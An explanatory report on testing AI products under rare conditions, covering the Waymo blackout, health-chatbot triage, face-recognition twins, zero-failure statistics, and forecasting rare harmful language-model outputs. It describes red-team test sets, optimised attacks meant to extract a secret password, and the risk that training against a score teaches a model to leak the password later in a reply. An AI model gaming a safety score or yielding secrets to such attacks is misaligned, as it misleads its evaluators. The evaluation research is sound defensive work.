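# Testing AI products under unlikely conditions, and how failures there affect trust

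## What counts as an unlikely condition, and why average accuracy hides it

Testing an AI product under unlikely conditions means putting it in situations it rarely or never meets in normal use, to learn whether it still works and, if not, how it fails. Aircraft makers test sensors in extreme temperatures and turbulence for the same reason. This testing is more important for AI products because they learn from examples, and there are few examples of rare events. The results matter to makers and regulators, and to users deciding which tasks to give the product.

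Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco do well on an ordinary day. In March 2026 the company told city supervisors that its cars there have 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers do, The Voice of San Francisco reported. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of the city, and traffic lights went dark. The cars were designed to treat a dark light as a four-way stop and occasionally ask remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the requests for confirmation spiked and created a backlog, and some cars stood still at intersections while they waited for a reply.

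SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure is a count of stoppages. Waymo told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 of its cars entered the outage zone, so some stalled more than once. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and an ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

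### Ordinary use, edge cases and operating conditions

Ordinary use means the inputs and conditions that make up most of what a product encounters. An edge case is a possible but rare input or situation, or one at the limit of what the maker built the product for. Operating conditions are the places, inputs and circumstances in which the maker says the product works.

An edge case can fall inside or outside a product's operating conditions, and a failure means something different in each. A dark traffic light was an edge case for Waymo, but the company had written a rule for it, so a car that stalls there is evidence against the company's claim that its cars can handle one. Outside the operating conditions, a product works correctly if it declines to act. The concern is that it will carry on as normal.

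Reliability means doing the task correctly and consistently across repeated runs and changed conditions, which is a stricter requirement than being right on average. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim is meaningful only when it comes with a definition of failure, the operating conditions, and evidence. Their operating conditions cover the intended users, the expected inputs, the tools the system depends on, and the attacks it should withstand. If any of these changes materially, the evidence is no longer valid.

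For generative AI, Pan and colleagues also count a system as successful when it detects that it lacks grounds for an answer and passes the case to a human. By that standard, each car that requested help during the blackout behaved reliably, but the fleet as a whole did not. A tester who examined these cars one at a time would have passed each of them.

Narrow reliability is reliability that holds in ordinary use and falls sharply outside it.

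### Where unusual conditions come from

Some unlikely conditions are natural events that rarely happen. For example, most people who ask a chatbot about their symptoms are not having an emergency. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health assistant on 60 written cases, each in 16 variations. Where a case had one correct answer, the assistant chose it 93% of the time for patients who should see a doctor within weeks, but 48% of the time for patients who should go to the emergency department at once. It never understated the urgency of textbook emergencies such as stroke. Its mistakes on emergencies were mostly about a worsening asthma attack, and sometimes about early diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

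The 48% is a fragile estimate, based on 64 answers to four case descriptions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran similar tests on other leading models. On an asthma case of their own, three models recommended emergency care in at most 24% of runs when they had to answer with a letter from A to D, and in every run when they could answer in their own words. The effect reversed on the four original cases, where the models understated the urgency in 17% of answers under the original format and in 50% of free-text answers. The free-text answers that understated it all advised seeing a doctor the same day. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that newer models still make this error. ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1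 understated the urgency of 8%, 16% and 22% of high-risk respiratory cases, with 50 cases each. The weakness is probably real, but its measured size depends on the test format, so the two should be reported together.

Other conditions are unusual because they differ from the data on which the product was trained. This is separate from how rare they are in the world, since training data can omit common situations and include many examples of rare ones. Record-breaking weather is a clean test because a record, by definition, exceeds everything previously measured at that place. An early global assessment found that AI weather models performed poorly on records and concluded that they cannot extrapolate well. *Beyond the record* (2026) disputes the test because these models give a single best guess, and even a perfect forecast of the average will look too low if only days that turned out extreme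 are scored. If a forecaster rightly expects 35 degrees, give or take a few, the forecast will look like an underestimate on every day that reaches 39. A fairer test would check whether the forecast gave the record a meaningful probability.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) describes such a test for heat records, using AI models that produce many forecasts side by side. The AI models missed fewer records than the raw forecasts from Europe's leading physics-based system, and their typical error on records was 1.4 to 2.9 degrees Celsius, compared with 2.8 to 4.1 for the raw physics forecasts. Statistically corrected physics forecasts did about as well as the AI. So unfamiliar input does not always cause failure, and a badly chosen score can make a good product look unreliable.

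The blackout belongs to another group, unusual combinations of common events. Waymo's cars had met dark signals and requested confirmation before that Saturday, and by Waymo's account the same procedure had worked in smaller outages. This time, hundreds of cars requested confirmation at once. A checklist that covered each hazard separately would have shown no failures.

Finally, an adversary may choose the input, and once they find one that works, they can use it every time, however rarely it would occur by chance. Apple puts the chance that a random person could unlock someone's phone with Face ID, its face recognition system, at less than one in a million. That figure doesn't cover a thief wearing a mask of the owner's face, which is why Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology* describes separate defences against masks. Good results under natural variation are therefore weak evidence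 of how a product will handle attacks. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) treat the two separately. They tested AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task in many steps by using tools or acting on other systems, under natural variation and accidental faults, and left attacks out.

### Two products with the same accuracy

Imagine two programs that read the amount due from scanned invoices. One invoice in a hundred is handwritten. The scattershot program errs at random, about once in a hundred invoices of either kind. The print-only program misreads every handwritten invoice and nothing else. Over 10,000 invoices their expected errors look like this:

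| Invoices | Number | Errors, scattershot program | Errors, print-only program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed | 9,900 | 99 | 0 |
| Handwritten | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| All | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Overall accuracy | | 99% | 99% |

Average accuracy cannot show the difference between these programs. Rabanser and colleagues make the same point about AI agents, so they score consistency, robustness, predictability and safety separately from accuracy.

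The print-only program is easier to test if someone thinks of handwriting, because one handwritten page exposes the fault. If the test set contains only printed invoices, the program scores 100% and goes on sale with the fault. Choosing pages carefully doesn't help with the scattershot program. The tester can only run many invoices and count the failures, and rarer failures require more invoices.

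It is also easier to warn users when the errors are confined to handwritten invoices. "Enter handwritten invoices yourself" fits on a label, and the user has to enter only one invoice in a hundred. Users of the program with scattered errors would need to check everything, and would lose much of the time it saved them. Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its work, but still be unacceptable on its own.

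Users have more reason to trust the print-only program if they know it fails on handwriting and can recognise handwriting before using it. For users who don't know this, the program can be much worse. If a small firm's suppliers all write by hand, the program will never work for that firm, even though its average accuracy is 99%.

Face recognition comes close to the print-only program. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, tested algorithms for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They set each algorithm's threshold so that it wrongly matched two different people of the same sex once in 10,000 comparisons, then ran it on photographs of twins. Five algorithms with good general performance wrongly matched identical twins in more than 99% of comparisons, and same-sex fraternal twins in 78% to 85%. Algorithms that did better on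 the general population did no better on twins. A stricter threshold would not solve the problem, because the system would then reject the right person too often to be useful.

Those algorithms were prototypes, but Face ID, which millions of people use, has the same weakness. Apple warns that false matches are more likely for twins, siblings who look like the user and children under 13, and it recommends a passcode to anyone concerned about this. The warning can be this short only because users can recognise the cases where the failure is more likely.

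### Trust, reliance and what a failure teaches

Trust is a person's belief that a product will do what they want, and researchers usually measure it by asking people. Reliance is acting on a product's output or handing it a task, and researchers measure it by observing behaviour. People can have either one without the other. A clerk may rely on an invoice reader they don't trust because their employer provides no other software, and someone may trust driverless taxis but never take one.

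Calibrated trust is trust that matches how well the product performs on the task at hand. A clerk who believes that the print-only program is right 99% of the time is correct about the average, but trusts the program slightly too little on printed invoices and far too much on handwritten ones.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) represents a user's mental model of an AI system as a function $m: x \to \{T, F\}$, which marks whether the user trusts the system to get each input $x$ right. We can compare this with a second function $f$, which marks whether the system actually gets $x$ right. The user trusts the system too much where $m$ is true and $f$ is false, and too little where $m$ is false and $f$ is true.

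In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) watched people build such a model. Online workers inspected objects on a simulated assembly line with advice from an AI system named Marvin. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16, and declining advice earned nothing, so accepting made money on average only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. (The researchers call acceptance "trust"; this report calls it "reliance".) When Marvin failed only in one describable situation, the share of workers who made the best choice rose with practice to 100%. When Marvin failed 85% of the time in that situation and 15% of the time everywhere else, the share stayed near 50%.

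One worker drew too narrow a lesson from a failure and kept trusting Marvin too much. Marvin erred on all small circles, but after losing on a small red circle, the worker began to reject its advice only on small red ones, kept accepting it on small blue ones, and lost again. A worker who concluded that Marvin was bad at everything small would have trusted it too little and rejected good advice.

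These workers saw failures often and learned the result after every decision, an advantage that users of a real product often lack. If one in a hundred invoices is handwritten, a clerk who processes 45 has a 64% chance of seeing none. From experience alone, a clerk who sees none will conclude that the print-only program never fails.

Knowing what triggers a failure helps users work around it. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a user study in which researchers planted failures in an AI that played a combat game. In one case, the AI stopped attacking if an enemy stood in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood a rule like this could lure the enemy elsewhere and keep using the AI. The paper suggests that a simpler, more consistent AI may make a better partner than a more capable one that is hard to predict.

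A fault can follow a rule that no user would guess. Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health the case of a man with suicidal thoughts. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms, and in none of 16 when it also included normal laboratory results. Although a tester can write that rule down, a person in distress cannot be expected to know it, and so couldn't predict when the banner would appear.

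Different parts of the problem need different kinds of evidence. Statistical theory gives the number of trials needed to find a rare failure or put a limit on its rate. Simulation can reveal sequences of events that no product has yet met in service. Controlled tests change one condition at a time, so they can link a failure to its cause, while adversarial scenarios show whether someone can cause a failure deliberately. Operating records show how often failures happen in practice. Experiments on people measure how an error affects trust and reliance, and surveys and usage data track what users report and whether they keep using the product.

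## How much testing it takes to find or rule out a rare failure

The scattershot invoice program from the previous section misreads about one invoice in a hundred. A tester who runs 100 invoices through it has a 37% chance of seeing no errors, because $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. If the program misread 5% of invoices, that chance would be only 0.6%. So finding no errors in 100 invoices is strong evidence against an error rate of 5%, but weak evidence against a rate of 1%.

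### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a product fails with the same unknown probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent tests. The chance that it passes all of them is $(1-p)^n$. To find the failure rate at which a clean result would be a 5% fluke, set this chance to 0.05 and solve for $p$:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The first approximation works when $n$ is large, and the second rounds 2.996 up to 3. Statisticians call the result a 95% upper limit on the failure rate, and they call the shortcut $3/n$ the rule of three. If the true rate were above the limit, the tests would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. It takes about 300 invoices tested without a failure to bring the limit down to 1%.

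The same number applies to finding a failure. If the true rate is 1%, 300 tests have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. A failure that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many tests to find or rule out.

Doctors used this rule long before AI testers did. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who read of an operation with no recorded complications or had not yet had a disaster themselves. They advised using $3/n$ only for more than 30 patients because the approximation is poor for smaller samples.

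Small numbers of test runs are common in practice. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) examines a rule that lets an AI agent act without human approval after ten approved actions in a row. By the exact formula, ten clean runs still allow a failure rate of up to 25.9%. Lowering that limit to 0.5% takes 598 clean runs, and an agent that fails 0.5% of the time still has a 99.3% chance of failing at least once in its next 1,000 actions. The ten runs also took place under human review, but the operator needs to know how often the agent fails without it.

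The upper limit is higher than a best guess would be. If a tester starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, ten clean runs lead to an estimated 1 in 12 chance, or 8.3%, that the next run will fail. Another standard starting point, which gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100%, leads to 4.5%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, criticise the rule of three for leaving out what people already know. They also warn that a deliberately cautious limit can lead to a bad decision if someone treats it as an estimate. Their criticism is fair, but it only helps testers who have good earlier evidence.

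### Miles needed to match human drivers

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the US research organisation RAND, applied the bound to driverless cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If each mile counts as one test, showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse takes

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 1.09 \times 10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

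without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

A test that allows no deaths requires the fewest miles, but even a safe fleet would probably fail it. Cars as safe as human drivers would cause three deaths on average over that distance, so they would pass only 5% of the time. Cars twice as safe would pass 22% of the time, and cars ten times as safe would pass 74% of the time. A test that allowed one death would require about 435 million miles.

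Once deaths occur, the tester has to estimate a rate, which takes far more driving. To get within 20% of the true rate, the tester needs to observe about $(1.96/0.2)^2 \approx 96$ deaths. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distance needed to show that driverless cars are 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance that the test detects the difference if it is real. They repeated the calculations for injuries and crashes, which are much more frequent:

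| What the driving should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than this, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below that of human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

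The 11 billion miles would take the 100 cars about 500 years. If driverless cars were only 5% safer, the distance needed would be 215 billion miles. Fleets have grown since 2016. The 800 or so Waymo cars caught in San Francisco's blackout could cover 275 million miles in about 19 months if they never stopped, but 11 billion miles would still take them 65 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot demonstrate safety before cars go on sale, and that developers also need other methods, such as simulation.

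Their calculation assumes nothing is known about the car except its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post to a mailing list on system safety, objects that nobody would build such a car without taking precautions that give some confidence in it before it drives. Its author and colleagues had reworked the problem to ask how much failure-free driving adds to that earlier confidence. They consider this more realistic, but strong claims remain hard to prove because confidence after safe driving depends heavily on how much confidence was justified beforehand. Much of the evidence must therefore come from the design work and earlier tests.

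### When a hundred tests are worth fewer than a hundred

The same arithmetic applies to chatbots. Developers often test them with a fixed set of harmful requests and report how many the model answered. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated what a clean result on such sets is worth. One widely used set, AdvBench, has 520 prompts, so no harmful answers would put the upper limit at 0.57%. For a set of 2,100 prompts, the limit would be 0.14%. The table gives the chance that a model with a given true failure rate passes without a single failure:

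| True failure rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Small tests are therefore useful for finding common failures. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 100 prompts will almost never get through AdvBench without giving one. A clean result is weak evidence against rare failures, because nearly every model would get one. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model's failure rate is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. A clean result on 520 prompts lowers the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 44%.

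These figures assume the tests are independent, but prompts in a test set often aren't. Many come from the same template with a few words changed, so a model that refuses one is likely to refuse the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of tests by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the size of each group of related prompts and $\rho$ is the correlation within a group. With groups of 10 and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts count as about 274 independent ones. With groups of 25 and the same correlation, they count as about 153.

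It can also be unclear what counts as one test. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's published safety results for Claude 2, an early chat model. The company sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported four prompts on which the model gave an answer worse than a standard refusal. That gives a failure rate per prompt. Users receive individual answers, but the failure rate per answer can't be calculated because the published figures don't include how many of the 1,640 answers were bad.

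More seriously, the bound applies only to the kind of input tested. If the print-only invoice program reads 10,000 printed invoices correctly, the rule of three limits its error rate to 0.03%, but only on printed invoices. Kaur compared the prompts in two safety test sets with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real ones, so the sets do not represent ordinary use. Their designers wanted them to represent real attacks, but no large public collection of real attacks exists to check them against.

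### One prompt in 100 million

Chatbots receive so many requests that even extremely rare failures happen. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that makes a chat model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. If one prompt in 100 million has this effect, a test of a million prompts has a 99% chance of including none of them. Ten billion uses would include about 100.

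If a product handles a million test prompts without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as three in a million. At that rate, ten billion uses would produce 30,000 failures. Lowering that upper limit to one in 100 million would take 300 million prompts without a failure, and a person or program would have to check every answer.

The expected number of failures equals the number of uses times the failure rate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses this formula to compare language models with similar test scores. It warns that the result depends on what counts as a failure, so it repeats the calculation with three definitions. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, the second also counts any answer that should have been a refusal, and the broadest adds gibberish.

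This is tail risk, the risk that comes from the rarest and worst cases and hardly shows up in an average. A developer can look for such cases with importance sampling, which tests the inputs most likely to cause a failure more often than they would normally occur, then corrects the estimate to account for this. But that means causing severe failures on purpose, which Schwarzer and Niekum point out may itself be dangerous. Alternatively, the developer can forecast severe failures from tests in which nothing has gone wrong.

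### How to forecast a failure that no test has produced

A clean test looks uninformative if the tester records only whether each answer was acceptable. Two queries can both get a safe answer when one would produce a harmful answer once in 50 attempts and the other once in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this difference. Most of them work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Their method has four steps:

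1. Measure each test query's elicitation probability $p$, the probability that the model's answer to this query shows the unwanted behaviour. One way is to sample many answers and take the share that show it.
2. Convert each probability into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, using natural logarithms. A higher score means a riskier query.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of how rare a score that high is. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score has a rarity of about one in 1,000, the second highest about two in 1,000, and so on. Then fit a straight line, $\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$, where $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$.
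4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use. The score that one query in $n$ exceeds is $\psi_n = -(\log n + b)/a$, and converting it back gives the probability $p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.001, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 0.01. Their scores are −1.93 and −1.53, so the score rises by about 0.41 each time the queries become ten times rarer. Extending the line gives the last two rows:

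| One query in | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.93 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | −1.53 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | −1.12 | 0.046 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | −0.72 | 0.13 (forecast) |

So the riskiest of 100,000 queries should produce the behaviour in about one attempt in eight, although no query in the test did so more than about once in 100. If the probability kept rising tenfold, as it did between the first two rows, it would reach 1 at one query in 100,000 and then exceed 1, which is impossible. Extrapolating the score avoids this, because the forecast probability can then approach 1 but never reach it.

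Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives the reason to expect a straight line. For a wide range of distributions, the largest value in a large sample follows one of three patterns. In one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of rarity becomes a straight line far out in the tail. Jones and colleagues argue informally that elicitation scores should follow this pattern, but their main evidence is that the forecasts work.

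The forecast above is for the single riskiest query, called the worst-query risk. The same line also gives the chance of at least one bad answer when each query is answered once, $1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the elicitation probability of query $i$. This chance can be high even if no single query is very risky. For example, 10,000 queries with an elicitation probability of 0.0001 each have a 63% chance of producing at least one bad answer.

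### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on simulated deployments small enough to measure directly, so they could check its results. For each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances, they had a language model write 100,000 queries that tried to draw out the answer. They then split the queries into small test sets of 100 to 1,000 and separate simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku, and the base model behind each.

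In most of these experiments, the unwanted behaviour was one specific sentence containing the dangerous information. A computer can directly calculate the probability that the model produces that sentence, which takes much less computation than sampling thousands of answers. But the calculation misses every other way to word the same information.

They compared the line with a simpler baseline, the log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The comparison tests whether focusing on the riskiest queries helps. They measured error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

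On worst-query risk, the line's forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for the log-normal baseline. The line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If the 1.7 average and the 72% describe the same set of forecasts, the other 28% missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. In most of the large misses in this experiment, the forecast and the true probability were probably both tiny, since the average error in the probability itself was below 0.02.

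The line's forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. A forecast that is too low gives the developer false confidence. A method with no bias would be too low half the time, so the line tends to overestimate the risk, which is the safer error.

Jones and colleagues also report that 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten when they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000. The 72% covers the whole range of test and deployment sizes. The line's forecasts improved considerably with larger tests. For a deployment of 10,000 queries, its average error was 2.15 with 100 test queries, slightly worse than the baseline's, and 1.29 with 1,000. The baseline hardly improved with the larger test.

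A smaller experiment measured something closer to what a developer wants to know. The researchers sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries, and counted an answer as harmful if it contained a key term anywhere. The average forecast error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. They included only substances for which the first 100 queries had not already shown a high risk, which are the cases where a developer would need a forecast.

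The largest simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times the size of the tests, and a popular chatbot's deployment is far larger. The queries in each test also came from the same source as those in the deployment. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when test and deployment queries differ, as they will if attackers adapt to the model or people find new uses for it.

### What the line cannot predict

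Schwarzer and Niekum identify two assumptions behind the forecast. The first is that the line stays straight out to the rarity being forecast. If scores rise faster than the line beyond the tested range, the forecast will be too low, and if they level off, it will be too high. The second is that the test includes the kinds of input that will cause the worst failures in use.

Adding a rare kind of query to the invented example shows why the second assumption matters. Suppose one query in 20,000 uses an unusual trick that works 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 95% chance of containing none of these. If it contains none, the line is unchanged and still forecasts 0.13 for the riskiest of 100,000 queries. But 100,000 queries will contain about five that use the trick, so the true figure will be 0.9.

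More careful statistics would not fix this. If a model's behaviour on common queries reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones, no method based only on common queries can predict how it will handle the rare ones.

Schwarzer and Niekum also show that chance alone pushes the forecast upwards. The highest score in a test of 1,000 queries is plotted at a rarity of about one in 1,000, but on average it is rarer than that, which tends to make the line too steep. This may partly explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low only a third of the time. But the upward push isn't a reliable safety margin, because a kind of input missing from the test can easily outweigh it.

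They then tried the forecast on real prompts, using 85,601 English prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word, testing eleven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). For every model, the forecast was too low at some of the deployment sizes they tried. With 44 test prompts, it was typically too low by a factor of 5 to 246 at each model's worst deployment size, depending on the model. Larger models were not consistently better or worse.

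This is good evidence that the forecast can fail on real prompts, but the factors exaggerate how badly it usually fails. They come from the worst deployment size for each model, and 44 prompts is less than half of the smallest test that Jones and colleagues used. In larger tests on one of the models, with a similar score and a deployment always ten times the size of the test, the forecast was too low on average with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000, and clearly too high with 25,000. A developer could not tell from the test alone whether the forecast was too low or too high.

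### Training a model so that its worst failures can be forecast

Since a better forecasting method can't solve the problem, Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead. They start with a large set of inputs and repeatedly split it at random into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. Each time, they fit the line to the small set, compare its forecast with the highest scores in the large one, and adjust the model to reduce the squared error.

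A model could satisfy this training by becoming riskier until its test results matched its worst failures. That happened in an early experiment without a safeguard. The forecast improved, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore adjusts an input's score only when the adjustment would lower it.

The researchers tested the method in a password game, in which a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, must keep a password secret while users try to get it. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks that a computer had optimised against the model, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none and a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. On passwords that the model had not seen in training, the method cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 57 before and about 1.8 after.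 Ordinary safety training, which lowers the probability of revealing the password, cut the squared error by a factor of less than 6, although it made the worst leak about as unlikely as the method did.

The second experiment was less favourable to the new training method. An agent had to cross a grid to reach a goal, and a few layouts contained many traps. The new method cut the squared error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training for a higher score, which cut it by a factor of 15. The new method did better only after a further correction to the forecasts, with a factor of 52 compared with 26 for ordinary training.

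In the first attempts on the toxic prompts, training damaged the models so badly that most of their replies to ordinary questions consisted of asterisks. Schwarzer and Niekum do not count the improved forecasts from those runs as evidence. With a gentler version, which limits how far training can move the scores, the model could still answer 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. This version cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast on 33 of 40 sets of prompts not used in training. The gain was much smaller than in the password game, but it came from real prompts and a model that still worked.

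Training against a score can teach a model to do well on that score alone. The password score was based only on the first token (a word or word fragment) of the reply, so a model might have learned to reveal the password later in the reply. To check, the researchers sampled 8,064 replies from a larger model before training and another 8,064 after, stopping each at 64 tokens. The password appeared in 388 replies before training and none after. The rule of three puts an upper limit of about 0.04% on the leak rate for those prompts, but the true limit is somewhat higher because the researchers sampled four replies to each prompt.

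No model trained in the study had more than 8 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the method works on the largest models. The method also needs a large collection of inputs that includes the rare kind, so that the model can learn from the forecast's mistakes. A developer with such a collection can make later forecasts from small tests more trustworthy, but still has to find the first example of any kind of failure that the collection doesn't cover.

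## Searching simulations for rare failures

A simulator lets a developer look for that first example without waiting for it to happen in service. A simulated crash hurts nobody, and the developer can repeat it exactly or run thousands of variations at once. But there are far too many combinations of roads, traffic and weather to try them all, so the developer has to choose which ones to simulate.

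### Choosing which situations to simulate

Engineers can use hazard analysis to choose what to test. In a standard form, failure mode and effects analysis, they list each way a system can fail, what would cause the failure, how they would detect it, and what would prevent it or limit the harm.

The list contains only what someone thought of, and it tends to treat the parts of a system one at a time. Pan and colleagues, who adapt the method to AI, describe a case in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it, though no single part seems to have failed. They also cite experiments in which AI agents built on the same model tended to fail together. If two agents each fail on 1% of tasks, an engineer who assumes their failures are independent will expect both to fail on one task in 10,000, but the true figure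 could be as high as one in 100.

Engineers can also reconstruct real crashes and near misses. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, lists reconstruction from driving logs and crash reports among the methods in use. A reconstructed event is certainly possible, unlike some events on a hazard list. But the records cover only what has happened, and most of the crashes in them involved human drivers, whose mistakes differ from those of a driverless car.

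Developers create more tests from each record by varying its details, such as having a pedestrian step out half a second earlier or making the road wet. These tests stay close to events that someone has already seen. They also become less realistic if the simulator only replays the recorded traffic, because the other cars will not react when the tested car does something new.

In an automated search, an algorithm chooses what happens in the simulation and learns from the results, so it can find combinations of events that nobody listed. However, Beard and Baheri warn in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems* (2022) that searches based on reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns by trial and error to earn a reward, tend to exploit failures they have already found and cover the rest poorly. Even a large number of crashes from such a search may therefore be variations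 of a single failure.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling can estimate how often simulated crashes would happen in service. It simulates rare conditions more often than they occur in service, then weights each failure to correct for this. A collection of crashes without these weights does not show how frequent they would be.

Let $x$ stand for everything that can vary in a trip, and let $P(x)$ be its natural probability. Let $I(x)$ be 1 if the trip ends in a failure and 0 if it does not. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all the trips that fail. If the simulator draws trips with a different probability, $q(x)$, the tester can multiply and divide by it without changing the total:

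$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_x P(x)\,I(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}\,I(x)$$

The expression on the right is an average over simulated trips, in which each failure counts as $P(x)/q(x)$, its natural probability divided by its sampling probability. The tester can therefore estimate the failure rate by adding these weights for all failures and dividing by the number of runs.

Suppose a driverless car meets a dark traffic light on one trip in 10,000, and crashes on 1% of those trips. A tester runs 10,000 simulated trips and puts a dark light in half of them:

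| | Trips with a dark light | Other trips |
|---|---|---|
| Natural share | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| Share of simulated runs | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight of each crash | 0.0002 | 1.9998 |
| Runs | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Crashes | 50 | 0 |
| Sum of weights | 0.01 | 0 |

The estimated crash rate is 0.01 divided by 10,000, or one crash per million trips. Without importance sampling, the tester would need about 50 million runs to see 50 of these crashes, which is 5,000 times as many.

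The simulation can't show how often a condition occurs in real use, so the tester has to get that figure from another source. If the tester assumes that dark lights occur on one trip in 10,000 when they actually occur on one in 1,000, the estimate will be ten times too low.

The estimate can also miss failures in conditions the tester did not think to emphasise. Suppose the car also crashes on one in a million of the other trips, which brings the true rate to two per million. There is a 99.5% chance that the 5,000 other runs contain no crash and the estimate is half the true rate. In the remaining 0.5% of cases, a single crash with a weight of 1.9998 pushes the estimate to about 100 times the true rate. The method is right on average over many repetitions, but a tester who runs it once will probably get an answer that is too low. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls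 this under-coverage and warns that it can make the estimate collapse even when the simulation produces plenty of failures. If the simulator never draws a condition, failures in that condition add nothing to the estimate, however many runs the tester does.

### Adaptive stress testing of aircraft collision avoidance

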